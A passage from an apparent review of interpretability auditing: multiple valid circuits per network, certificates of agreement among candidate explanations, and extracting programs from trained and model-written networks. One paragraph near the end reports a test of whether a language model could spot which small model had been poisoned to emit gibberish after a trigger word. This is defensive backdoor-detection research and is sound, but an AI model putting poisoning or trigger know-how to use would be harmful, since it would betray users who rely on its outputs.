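3. For every neuron in these circuits, list the logic gates that fit its activations, and keep each combination of gates that stays consistent up to the output.

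The algorithm-first search starts from a Boolean formula for XOR. It tries assigning the formula's intermediate values to different groups of neurons and keeps the assignments that pass every interchange intervention.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. In the algorithm-first search, the researchers tried only two formulas and found perfect mappings for both. There were 159 of these mappings, even after leaving out any that a broader mapping contained.

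One neuron can have several interpretations. In network P, neuron h1 is 0 on input 00, 1 on 01 and 10, and 2 on 11. It represents "a OR b" if the auditor sets the threshold between "off" and "on" at 0.5, and "a AND b" if they set it at 1.5. The second choice fails in network P because h2 also represents "a AND b", so both neurons would be off on 00 and 01, which need different outputs. In larger circuits, both choices can remain possible. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. In 12 of them, one neuron computes NOT (a AND b) and its neighbour computes NOT (a OR b). In the other 12, the two neurons swap roles.

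These counts need some care. The circuit-first search didn't use interchange interventions, so some of its 45,500 explanations might fail one. Some of the rivals are also nearly the same. In that other XOR network, the researchers tested 56 formulas and four passed. One was *not-both*, and another was

NOT ((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b)),

which is *not-both* with its parts negated, on the same neurons. The other two repeat a step that they don't need. An auditor who merged such variants would have only one algorithm left for this network, although two different neurons could each stand for "a OR b".

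As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations, among networks with at least one valid explanation, rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds, because the researchers counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

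Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts significantly up to four gates, with no clear change beyond that. The researchers had expected a decrease, since a network with more to do has to use its neurons more efficiently. Language models do many tasks, so this effect might help an auditor, but they also have far more components. Longer training helped less. Networks with a lower final error still had many explanations, as did untrained networks that happened to compute a gate.

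The researchers also trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the full network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

### Different circuits in one language model

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for several and compare them. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this mainly with GPT-2 small, an early language model. One of their tasks uses prompts such as "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a key to", where the correct next word is "Ann".

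One method finds a circuit, then searches again with a penalty for reusing its connections. It runs each circuit alone, with all other connections set to zero. On the names task, circuit A had 1,158 connections and circuit B had 1,289. Both got every test prompt right, though they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. On eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%. After 20 searches on the names task, 7,382 connections had appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 in all of them.

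This shows that very different parts of the model can each do the task, but not that the full model uses them as separate routes. When the researchers removed circuit A from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give, even though 93% of circuit B's connections were still in place. Circuit B can do the task alone, but apparently not while the rest of the damaged model is running.

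A circuit of three connections gets 86.7% of the prompts right. It runs from the input through the first layer's neurons to one attention head, and from there to the output. The part of the head that sets its attention weights receives no input, so the head has to weight every position equally. It can respond to which names occur and how often, but not to who did what. This is probably enough because the wrong name appears twice in each prompt and the right one only once. An auditor could test this by adding a sentence that mentions Ann again. If the full model still answered correctly and the small circuit didn't, they would be using different methods.

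Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that models should contain several such circuits. It makes three main assumptions:

- The effects of the connections on the output roughly add up.
- The model's preferred answer leads all others by some minimum margin.
- Each circuit's output scores are close enough to the full model's that the preferred answer can't change.

The next step is to count circuits. Suppose we round each circuit's total effect on the test prompts, so that circuits with similar effects fall into the same bin. If there are more circuits than bins, at least two circuits must share a bin. If there are many more, some pair in the same bin must also have little overlap.

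But sharing a bin only makes two circuits similar to each other, and both could be wrong in the same way. The argument doesn't prove that they are close to the full model, because that is its third assumption. The counting also works only for short tests. In the proof's version of GPT-2 small, a circuit is a subset of 156 attention heads and blocks of neurons, which allows at most about 6 × 10^45 circuits of any one size. If the result on each prompt can fall into ten bins, 46 prompts give 10^46 combinations, more than the number of circuits, so the argument no longer guarantees a match. The experiments used about 32,500 finer connections, so there are many more possible circuits and the guarantee would hold for longer tests. Even so, the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

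### One mechanism or many?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. It used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the sixth word. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data and added a mixed condition. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

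In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared an average of 37% of their connections, but circuits from repeated searches within one band shared only 38%. Most of the difference between bands therefore came from the search itself, so the low overlap is little evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

The researchers then added the connections found in only one band's circuits to the core that all conditions shared. The resulting accuracy gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the band the connections came from. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to close at least 99% of the gap between the shared core and the full circuits. The researchers conclude that the circuits are different samples of the same mechanism.

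One experiment tested whether the method could detect a real difference, using small transformers trained on two rules. A word at the start of the prompt determined whether the network should copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one. In six networks, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the result for word frequency more convincing, although the two rules were designed to be easy to tell apart.

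The interchange interventions are weaker evidence. Each one copied the model's whole internal state at the last word from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. But these scores come from late layers, where the state may already contain the answer. If it does, copying the state also copies the answer, whichever algorithm produced it.

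Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would write the same thing about the same model. Using GPT-2 small and the names task, Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including how to score connections, what to put in place of removed activations and how to measure performance. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how widely the behaviour was spread.

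Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) to late layers. Part of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits.

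Mahale also checked whether the circuits were right on the same prompts, using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The result was 0.015, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, and as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues.

But kappa is a poor test of this. Suppose two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and their errors are unrelated. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of prompts, but kappa is 0. A low kappa shows that the circuits make different mistakes, even if both do the task well. In Mahale's data, raw agreement rose from 52% to 92% as accuracy rose from 51% to 95%. A third of the circuits had only ten connections and were barely better than guessing, so we shouldn't expect them to agree with each other.

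The same problem affects one result from Bayat Makou and colleagues. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. The circuits' average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96%, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. The main evidence for the paper's conclusion is therefore the transfer tests.

The two studies don't really conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept the method fixed and changed the inputs, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale changed the method and included many circuits that hardly worked. A consistent method may find equivalent circuits, while changing the method may alter what an analyst reports. To settle the matter, someone could run the transfer tests on Mahale's most accurate circuits.

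Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits may differ: the search may be unstable, one mechanism may have several minimal circuits, or the model may contain several independent mechanisms. Only the last would require an auditor to keep more than one algorithm. Their results support the first two explanations and leave the third open. Removing one circuit and checking whether another takes over would test the third directly. Chen and colleagues' circuits A and B did badly on this test, but the search that found them also favoured circuits whose removal breaks the task.

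### Preferring the simplest survivor

An auditor who needs a single answer could choose the simplest candidate that passed every test. If the auditor committed to short candidates in advance, there is good reason to trust this candidate's predictions on similar inputs. There are fewer short candidates than long ones, so it is less likely that one fits the evidence by luck. But this argument gives no reason to think that the network follows the same steps as the candidate.

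Simplicity also depends on the hypothesis language. With AND, OR and NOT, *not-both* needs four operations and *only-one* needs five, so the auditor would choose *not-both*, which would be wrong for network Q. If the language also had a single operation for "x but not y", each algorithm would need three operations, and simplicity would not decide between them.

For circuits, Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask whether it makes sense to reject a completely different explanation because it has one extra component. The three-connection circuit in GPT-2 small is by far the simplest explanation of the names task, but it probably leaves out most of what the model does. It is safer to use simplicity to decide which candidates to test first, or to set starting probabilities that evidence can overturn.

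### Asking for more evidence

Only richer interventions can shrink the version space. With XOR, for example, a single interchange intervention separates two algorithms that agree on every input. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter standards, under which an explanation should account for all of the network's states, and researchers should show that any component they leave out has no effect. A circuit that works alone would fail this standard if the parts outside it also influenced the answer.

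*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any intervention within a given resource limit separates two candidates. The problem becomes manageable if each intervention may change only a few variables.

More evidence might never single out one algorithm. Méloux and colleagues compare the problem to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Two candidate algorithms could likewise make the same predictions for every intervention the auditor can perform. A network could also contain two working routes to the same answer, in which case the correct candidate would include both, and the auditor would be wrong to choose between them.

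### Accepting any survivor that works

A pragmatist would say that an explanation only has to serve its purpose. An engineer who wants to correct a model's mistakes, for example, can use any explanation that correctly predicts the effect of the correction. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about distributed alignment search, a method that looks for good rotations of the activations. Critics said its interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. The method's defenders replied, in part, that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the model.

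Pluralists go further and argue that several explanations can be correct at once, because they answer different questions or leave out different details. This view fits Clock and Pizza, if both are versions of a more general method. But it doesn't resolve the cases that Méloux and colleagues counted, since those explanations answer the same question at the same level of detail.

The main problem with the pragmatic view is that an explanation may work only where the auditor has tested it. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures of three coloured digits. The first digit indicates which of the other two to use, and the label is whether that digit is at least 5. In the training images, digits with high values are close to red and those with low values are close to green. After training on 60,000 examples, the classifiers made no errors on new images of the same kind. But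 when one digit was edited so that its colour no longer matched its value, their labels differed from those given by the shape-based rule on 26% of the edits, because they had learned to use the colours. The explanation that they used the shapes would have passed every test on unedited images.

### Reporting what every survivor predicts

The auditor can also leave the choice open and report only what all the survivors agree on. Take the black box from the first section, after it has returned yes on 111 and no on 011. Four conjunctions remain, and they make these predictions for the inputs that the auditor hasn't tried:

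| Input | x1 | x1 AND x2 | x1 AND x3 | x1 AND x2 AND x3 | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 001, 010 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 100 | yes | no | no | no | undecided |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | no | undecided |
| 110 | yes | yes | no | no | undecided |

The auditor doesn't know the rule but can still report that the box returns "no" whenever x1 is 0. The same approach works for algorithms. *Not-both* and *only-one* agree on all four outputs and on 10 of the 16 interchange interventions at h1. If both survive, the auditor can report these shared predictions and list the other six interventions as open questions.

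The surviving candidates should agree on predictions, but they don't have to share components. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. An auditor who reported only these connections would have described something that hardly works, even though circuits from different bands behaved alike in the transfer tests.

This rule may leave the auditor with little to report, especially if the language is broad. A more lenient rule would accept a claim if most survivors support it. Mahale proposes that evidence is good enough to file if the most common claim has a share of at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated disagreement. Even the vaguest statement in the study reached only 72.9%, below the most lenient requirement of 80%. But this share depends on which settings the analyst includes. One of the four performance measures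 accounted for 52% of Mahale's surviving circuits, because most circuits evaluated with the other three were rejected.

A more serious weakness is that the surviving rules can all agree and still be wrong if the language does not include the true rule. For instance, if the box returns yes whenever x1 and x2 are equal, it returns yes on 000 and 001, where all four conjunctions predict no.

### A certificate of agreement

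Khanzadeh and colleagues turn the rule into a procedure with a guarantee. The auditor first decides which interventions matter and limits how far they can depart from the original input. The auditor then runs the distinguishing-input loop, using these interventions in place of inputs, until the surviving candidates agree on every allowed intervention.

Suppose the true candidate h* was on the original list and the results are accurate. Then h* has never made a wrong prediction, so it is still among the survivors. Since all the survivors agree, every survivor h satisfies

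h(e) = h*(e) for every allowed intervention e.

The auditor can check the stopping condition without knowing which surviving algorithm the network runs. The guarantee comes from this condition, so it holds however the auditor chooses among the interventions that distinguish the surviving algorithms.

The researchers tested this on networks that read the coloured digits. Each candidate specifies how much a digit's shape and colour affect the network's internal reading of it. These quantities are continuous, so there are infinitely many candidates to compare. The researchers therefore used an exact solver to check whether the output probabilities of any two candidates that passed every test could differ by more than 0.05. The allowed interventions recoloured a digit or swapped it for one of the other size.

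In the main test, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image. For 96% of the images, the true description was among the candidates, and every certificate for those images was correct when the researchers checked it against all the allowed interventions. Choosing at random among interventions that separated the remaining candidates took about a third more interventions, and choosing at random among all interventions took more than eight times as many.

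The researchers also built three networks that none of the candidates described. In every candidate, one internal unit represents the first digit and determines which of the other two digits the network uses. In these three networks, a separate part controlled that choice and the unit had no effect on it. Because all the candidates described the unit the same way, the procedure gave no reason to test it. When the researchers allowed interventions on the unit and raised the cost limit, 97% of the runs ended with a false certificate.

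Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of these false certificates. In general, if the survivors' shared predictions are wrong on a share ρ of the allowed interventions, the number of random tests needed to catch the error with probability 1 − β is about

ln(1/β) / ρ.

Thirty tests give the auditor a 95% chance of catching an error that affects 10% of interventions. Passing them all makes a large error unlikely, but it can't show that the list of candidates includes the algorithm the network runs.

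Language models would be much harder to certify. In the digit networks, each digit had its own subnetwork that ended in a single known unit, so the auditor already had the alignment map. The solver could also check every candidate at once, because the candidates had a simple mathematical form. An auditor of a language model would usually have only a sample of the possible algorithms. Agreement within that sample can't certify a prediction, because an algorithm outside it could also pass every test and predict something different.

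## Extracting programs from trained networks, small and large

Several methods turn a trained network into a program that does roughly what the network does, so an auditor doesn't have to invent every candidate algorithm. These methods work best on tiny networks, and each runs into a different obstacle as networks grow.

### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each symbol. It resembles a finite automaton, except that the hidden state can take a practically unlimited number of values. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, looked for the automaton that such a network imitates. They used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It builds an automaton from the answers to two types of question:

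- A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language.
- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, for a string on which it is wrong.

Suppose a network accepts strings of *a* and *b* that contain an even number of *a*s. It accepts the empty string and rejects "a", so these two strings must lead to different states. It also accepts "b" and "aa" but rejects "ab". The simplest automaton that fits these answers has two states, where each *a* switches the state and each *b* leaves it unchanged. L* proposes this automaton in its first equivalence query. If the answer is a counterexample, L* adds at least one state and proposes a new automaton, so a language that needs n states takes at most n equivalence queries.

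Researchers can answer a membership query by running the network on the string, but equivalence queries are harder because nobody can run it on every string. Weiss and colleagues divided the space of hidden states into regions and treated each region as one state, which gave them a second, rougher automaton. They then looked for a string on which this automaton and L*'s proposal disagreed, and ran the network on it. If L*'s proposal was wrong, they gave L* the string as a counterexample, and if the rough automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions. The procedure stopped when the two automata agreed or time ran out. As in the distinguishing-input loop, a disagreement between two hypotheses determined the next test. The procedure exposed mistakes in networks that had classified all their test strings correctly.

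L* needs many more runs of the network when there are more symbols, because it has to determine where every symbol leads from every state. With 2 symbols and 10 states, there are 20 transitions to determine. With a language model's vocabulary of 50,000 and 1,000 states, there are 50 million, and each needs at least one run. The extracted automaton also describes only the function the network computes. L* is designed to find the smallest automaton that recognises the language, so two networks that recognise it through different steps would give the same automaton.

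### Python code from recurrent networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, made more use of the hidden states. Their system, MIPS, works in four steps:

1. Train many recurrent networks of different sizes on a task, and look for the smallest one that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify its weights without changing its outputs.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
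4. Search for the simplest formulas that connect the labels, and write them as Python code.

The second step is possible because a network can store the same information in many ways. If h is the hidden state and A is any invertible matrix, a network that stores A × h instead can give the same outputs once its other weights are adjusted to match. Which version training produces is more or less random. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, MIPS without this step produced a program full of constants such as 190, 472 and 480. With this step, it produced a program that stored the last five numbers and added them.

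The labels in the third step are often easy to see. In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. Whole numbers appear as evenly spaced points. For instance, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 represent 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 and then increased by 0.2.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks that recurrent networks could learn perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 language model given only example inputs and outputs, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. For binary addition, MIPS found the carrying method taught in school, and the researchers used a proof checker to show that the extracted code adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the code, so the network could still differ from it on an untested input.

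Michaud and colleagues describe two main reasons why MIPS fails. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the table of labels, so no simple formula fitted. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number, the network stored information as continuous values that did not form clusters. The search for labels also grows very quickly with the number of clusters, because MIPS tries every way of assigning bit labels to them. There are 24 assignments for four clusters, 40,320 for eight and about 21 trillion for sixteen.

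The first step is a bigger problem for an auditor, who has to work with a network that someone else trained. MIPS can use a tiny network that suits the extraction, and 16 of the tasks needed a hidden state of only one number.

### Transformers that train into a discrete form

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) redesigned the transformer to make programs easier to extract. In an ordinary transformer, each component reads the sum of all earlier components' outputs. In their discrete transformer, each component appends its result to a list of separate numbers, and later components select which numbers to read. An attention head copies a number from one position in the sequence, while a small arithmetic unit, usually with two inputs, computes a new number. Each selection starts as a blend of several options and becomes a single choice as a "temperature" setting is gradually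 lowered during training.

The researchers then extract the program one component at a time. For each head, they test whether it copies from a fixed distance back or copies the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each arithmetic unit, they use symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits recorded inputs and outputs. Finally, they work backwards from the network's output, replacing each number with the formula that produced it.

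One of their tasks is XOR, applied to the current bit x and the previous bit y. The extracted program computes

v = 3.57 × (x − 0.41) × (y − 0.41) − 0.61

and then outputs −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y. Apart from rounding, this simplifies to x + y − 2xy, which is a correct formula for XOR. But the simplified formula no longer shows the steps. In arithmetic, *not-both* is (x + y − xy) − xy and *only-one* is x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y, and both of these also multiply out to x + y − 2xy. An auditor who wants to know which algorithm a network runs should therefore keep the version before simplification.

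The extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. They scored 0.99 on binary addition, 0.98 on balanced parentheses, 0.67 on division by three and 0.02 on the motion of a particle in a magnetic field. The method also worked on five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't handle. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, so these results don't show how often a suitable formula exists.

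Restricting the network changed which algorithm it learned. To find the larger of two numbers, it normally used an arithmetic unit. When the researchers removed those units, it learned to copy the larger number with an attention head. In a task about a spring, it normally learned

y(t) = y(t−1) − y(t−2) + x(t).

When they hid the two previous values of y, it learned

y(t) = −y(t−3) + x(t) + x(t−1),

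which follows from applying the first rule twice. An auditor could use such restrictions to generate candidates for a task, but each one comes from a different network. The experiment doesn't show which of them an existing network runs.

The researchers used small models, mostly with one or two layers and sequences of ten items. Larger models contained redundant parts, such as several heads that copied the same number. A four-layer model's program for adding two numbers had 78 lines, and a penalty on unnecessary outputs cut it to 22. Units with two inputs are too simple for some tasks. A small model needed units with three inputs to compute the parity of three bits, but adding inputs makes the formula search harder. The main obstacle for an auditor is that the method requires training a special network from the start, so the auditor can't apply it to an existing one.

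### Decompiling ordinary small transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, trained transformers in the usual way and translated each whole network into D-RASP, a version of RASP whose operations match a transformer's closely enough for the translation to be exact. They then deleted as much of each program as they could.

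The first translation is enormous because it keeps a separate variable for every route that information can take through the network. It starts with two variables, one for the symbols and one for their positions. Each attention head makes a new version of every existing variable, and the step after attention then doubles the total. With H heads per layer, the number of variables therefore grows by a factor of 2 × (H + 1) per layer. The number of lines grows even faster, since each head needs a line for every pair of variables that it could compare. For four heads per layer, the researchers' formula gives:

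| Layers | Variables | Lines in the first translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

The full program for a model with the 12 layers and 12 heads per layer of GPT-2 small would have about 6 × 10^32 lines. The researchers avoid writing it out by pruning in stages. Early on, removing one connection between components deletes many lines at once. They expand only the surviving connections into finer detail.

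An automatic procedure decides which connections to remove by minimising

(difference from the network's predictions) + λ × (expected number of connections kept).

It replaces each removed connection with a constant. A larger λ gives a shorter but less accurate program, so the researchers try many values. They also try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations, such as "select the matching symbol". Finally, they choose the shortest program that matches the network on at least 90% of test inputs. A program matches on an input only if it agrees with the network at every position that training scored.

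Two networks, one with a single layer and one with four, were trained to find the most frequent symbol in a string. Translated into code, the first took 56 lines and the second 16,201,616. The researchers reduced each translation to three lines. The program averages over all the symbols, which gives the share of each, and predicts the one with the largest share.

Another program handles parentheses nested up to four deep. Attention produces each symbol's share of the text so far rather than its count, but every string begins with a start marker that occurs only once, so the marker's share equals the share of one symbol. The program allows another opening parenthesis as long as the share of opening parentheses minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the marker's share. For maximum depths of 2 and 12, the networks learned more complicated variants that weighted opening and closing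 parentheses differently.

### When decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. For 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks, they found at least one network that still worked on the longer inputs. In their main set of models for these tasks, they could decompile every network that generalised this way and none of the others. On 17 formal languages, decompilation worked for 9 of the 14 networks that generalised and for none of the 3 that didn't.

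The link between generalisation and decompilation is not exact. When Huang and colleagues retrained the networks with different random seeds, they could decompile at least three that had not generalised. On one copying task, all ten networks generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

Extraction usually fails first at layer normalisation, which rescales the activations by an amount that depends on the input. A network can be translated into D-RASP only if a fixed rescaling works almost as well. For most networks that failed to generalise, it did not, and most of their connections were also necessary.

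The researchers also took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and tried to match them on short inputs alone. Three met the 90% criterion after the first stage of pruning, but for the other three the match stayed close to zero. High accuracy on familiar inputs therefore doesn't guarantee that there is a short program to find.

The researchers see these failures as informative, because they expect networks that don't generalise to lack a short program. But they acknowledge that the method can also miss a program that exists, and an auditor would find it hard to tell which had happened. The method is also least reliable on networks that behave well on familiar inputs and differently on others, which may be the networks an auditor most needs to check.

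The 90% criterion can also miss rare behaviour. If a network follows one rule on 99% of inputs and a second rule on the other 1%, a program with only the first rule passes easily. Since the researchers choose the shortest program that passes, pruning would tend to remove the second rule. This is harmless for a study of sorting or counting, but an auditor looking for rare behaviour would need a stricter criterion and tests aimed at unusual inputs.

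### Programs for the attention heads of language models

Nobody has decompiled a whole language model in this way. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) instead wrote a program for each of the 1,664 attention heads in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. Each program takes a sentence and predicts how much the head will attend from each position to each token (a word or piece of a word).

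The researchers recorded the attention patterns on simple children's stories. They gave a summary of each head's strongest connections to another language model, which wrote a Python program and then revised it once after seeing where it did well and badly. The whole set cost about $150. To score a program, they compared the real attention weights A with the predicted weights B:

overlap = Σ min(A, B) / Σ max(A, B),

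where the sums run over all pairs of positions. Suppose a head divides its attention between three words as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 1, 0 and 0. The overlap is 0.7 / 1.3, or 54%, although the program puts 70% of the attention in the right place.

With the best program for each head, the average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. At these scores, the programs put roughly 82% to 88% of the attention in the right place. BERT, which can attend to later words as well as earlier ones, scored much lower.

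"Best" here means the best of all the programs written for any head in the model. It was rarely the one written for the head in question. An appendix compares the two for two of the models, though its averages for the best program are lower than those in the main text:

| Model | Heads | Average overlap, program written for the head | Average overlap, best program | Heads for which another head's program was best |
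|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 46% | 61% | 95.8% |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 28% | 67% | 99.9% |

A head's own program was the best for only 6 of 144 heads in GPT-2 and 1 of 704 in TinyLlama. Shuffling the programs among the heads would give about one match in each model. Matches are rare partly because many programs are nearly the same. For example, many heads attend mostly to the first word, so a slightly better version of that program will be the best for all of them. But near-duplicates can't explain why the average overlap in TinyLlama rises from 28% to 67% when each head's own program is replaced with the best one in the collection. The program written for a head often described it poorly, and the collection already contained a much better one.

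An auditor who had looked at only one head would have missed the problem, because they would have had a readable program with a moderate score and no rival to compare it with. The comparison exposed the problem by testing every head against hundreds of alternatives, which is closer to how a version space works. The winning program may also have rivals outside the collection, since the language model wrote fewer than 4,000 programs in total.

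### What happens when programs replace heads

Hayes and colleagues also put the programs into the models, replacing the heads' own attention patterns. They started with the heads that had the highest overlap and measured perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting text. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across the three decoder models (those that attend only to earlier words). The choice of program mattered, since programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% after only 5% to 10% of the heads had been replaced.

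Deleting the same heads is a more useful comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, perplexity was worse after deletion than after replacement at every level the researchers tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were deleted or replaced. The researchers suggest that many of the first heads replaced contribute very little.

On question-answering tests, replacing 30% to 40% of the models' heads with programs did not significantly reduce performance. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method almost completely captures what those heads do. This evidence is weak for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, because deleting heads gave nearly the same scores until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. The scores are therefore little evidence that the programs do what the original heads did. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence.

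Even a perfect set of these programs would not be an algorithm for the whole model. They predict where a head attends, but not what information it passes on, and they leave out the blocks of neurons between the attention layers. They also take the text as input, while a head deep in the model takes activations computed by earlier layers. A program could predict such a head's attention by using a grammar tool to find the subject of a sentence, without showing how the model finds it.

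### Networks whose weights a language model wrote

In November 2026, decompilation worked perfectly on a network with 20,486 weights that plays Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, had written every weight in a single reply, without training the network or running any code. Researchers at MIT had first reported this ability, and *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it.

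They then asked two language models, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to translate the network back into Python. The models could analyse the weights and read the rules of the game but were told not to run the network. Both finished within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The two programs also described the same steps. The network ignores the bricks and uses two neurons to track which way the ball is moving and four to predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

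This was possible because Astra had designed a program and translated it into weights, much as a compiler translates source code. Only 815 of the weights are non-zero, and many of those are so large that neurons act as on/off switches. In a network trained to play the same game, nearly all the weights are non-zero, and a typical one has a size of 0.08. Even the weak networks that other language models wrote could be decompiled perfectly, including their mistakes.

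Language models did much worse on trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games, two of which they had designed themselves, and showed Astra the weights. Astra recovered the board layout every time but mostly missed how the games worked. For example, in a game about hitting moles, its description had the player collecting them by stepping on them. In another test, Astra had to find which of two small language models the researchers had trained to produce gibberish after a trigger word. It picked the right one in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples were present throughout training, but it never identified the trigger.

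Auditors can still practice on written networks, because they know the right answer in advance. Practice runs could show whether a method ever deletes the correct candidate, but success doesn't show that the method will work on a trained network.

### One answer at a time

All these extraction methods search through many possible programs and report one, or one for each component. None of them reports everything that fits.

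| Method | What it returns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| L* with a recurrent network | one automaton, as small as possible | other procedures for the same function |
| MIPS | the shortest program it finds | longer formulas and other ways to label the clusters |
| Discrete transformer | one formula or copying rule per component | other formulas that fit the same component |
| D-RASP decompilation | the shortest program with a 90% match | longer programs that also pass |
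| Programs for attention heads | the highest-scoring program for each head | programs that score almost as well |
| Decompiling written networks | one program from each language model | any other program that fits |

The omitted programs do occur in practice. Huang and colleagues repeated the pruning with different settings for 21 networks and looked at every run that reached 90%. For 10 networks, all of these runs gave the same program. For the other 11, at least one run gave a different program. Most of the differences were small, since for 17 of the 21 networks one set of connections always contained the other. But an auditor who saw only the shortest program would not know whether a different one had also passed.

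Different connections can also produce the same program. Ten networks trained with different random seeds to find the most frequent symbol had seven different sets of connections after pruning, but all ten gave the same program. This fits Bayat Makou and colleagues' finding that circuits that look different may share a mechanism. The result also suggests that auditors should compare programs, where possible, before counting two circuits as rival explanations.

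Some of these methods would need only small changes to return several candidates. Hayes and colleagues already score each head against a collection of programs, so they could keep every program within, say, two percentage points of the best. A join could store these options compactly, but the auditor would still have to test combinations in the model, because programs that each work alone may fail together. Huang and colleagues could also keep every program that reaches 90%. In both cases the list would contain only programs the search found, so the auditor could draw candidates for a version space from it but couldn't use it to show that the version space was complete.

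### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

Searching for a circuit also becomes difficult as networks grow. A network with n components has 2^n subsets of them. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and blocks of neurons, which gives about 9 × 10^46 subsets.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether a better method could avoid such a search. They proved that many versions of the problem are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks like P and Q. Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output is NP-hard even for a single input. If the circuit has to work on every possible input, even checking one proposed circuit can require searching for an input on which it fails. Many versions stay hard when features of the network or circuit are limited, or when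 an approximate answer is enough.

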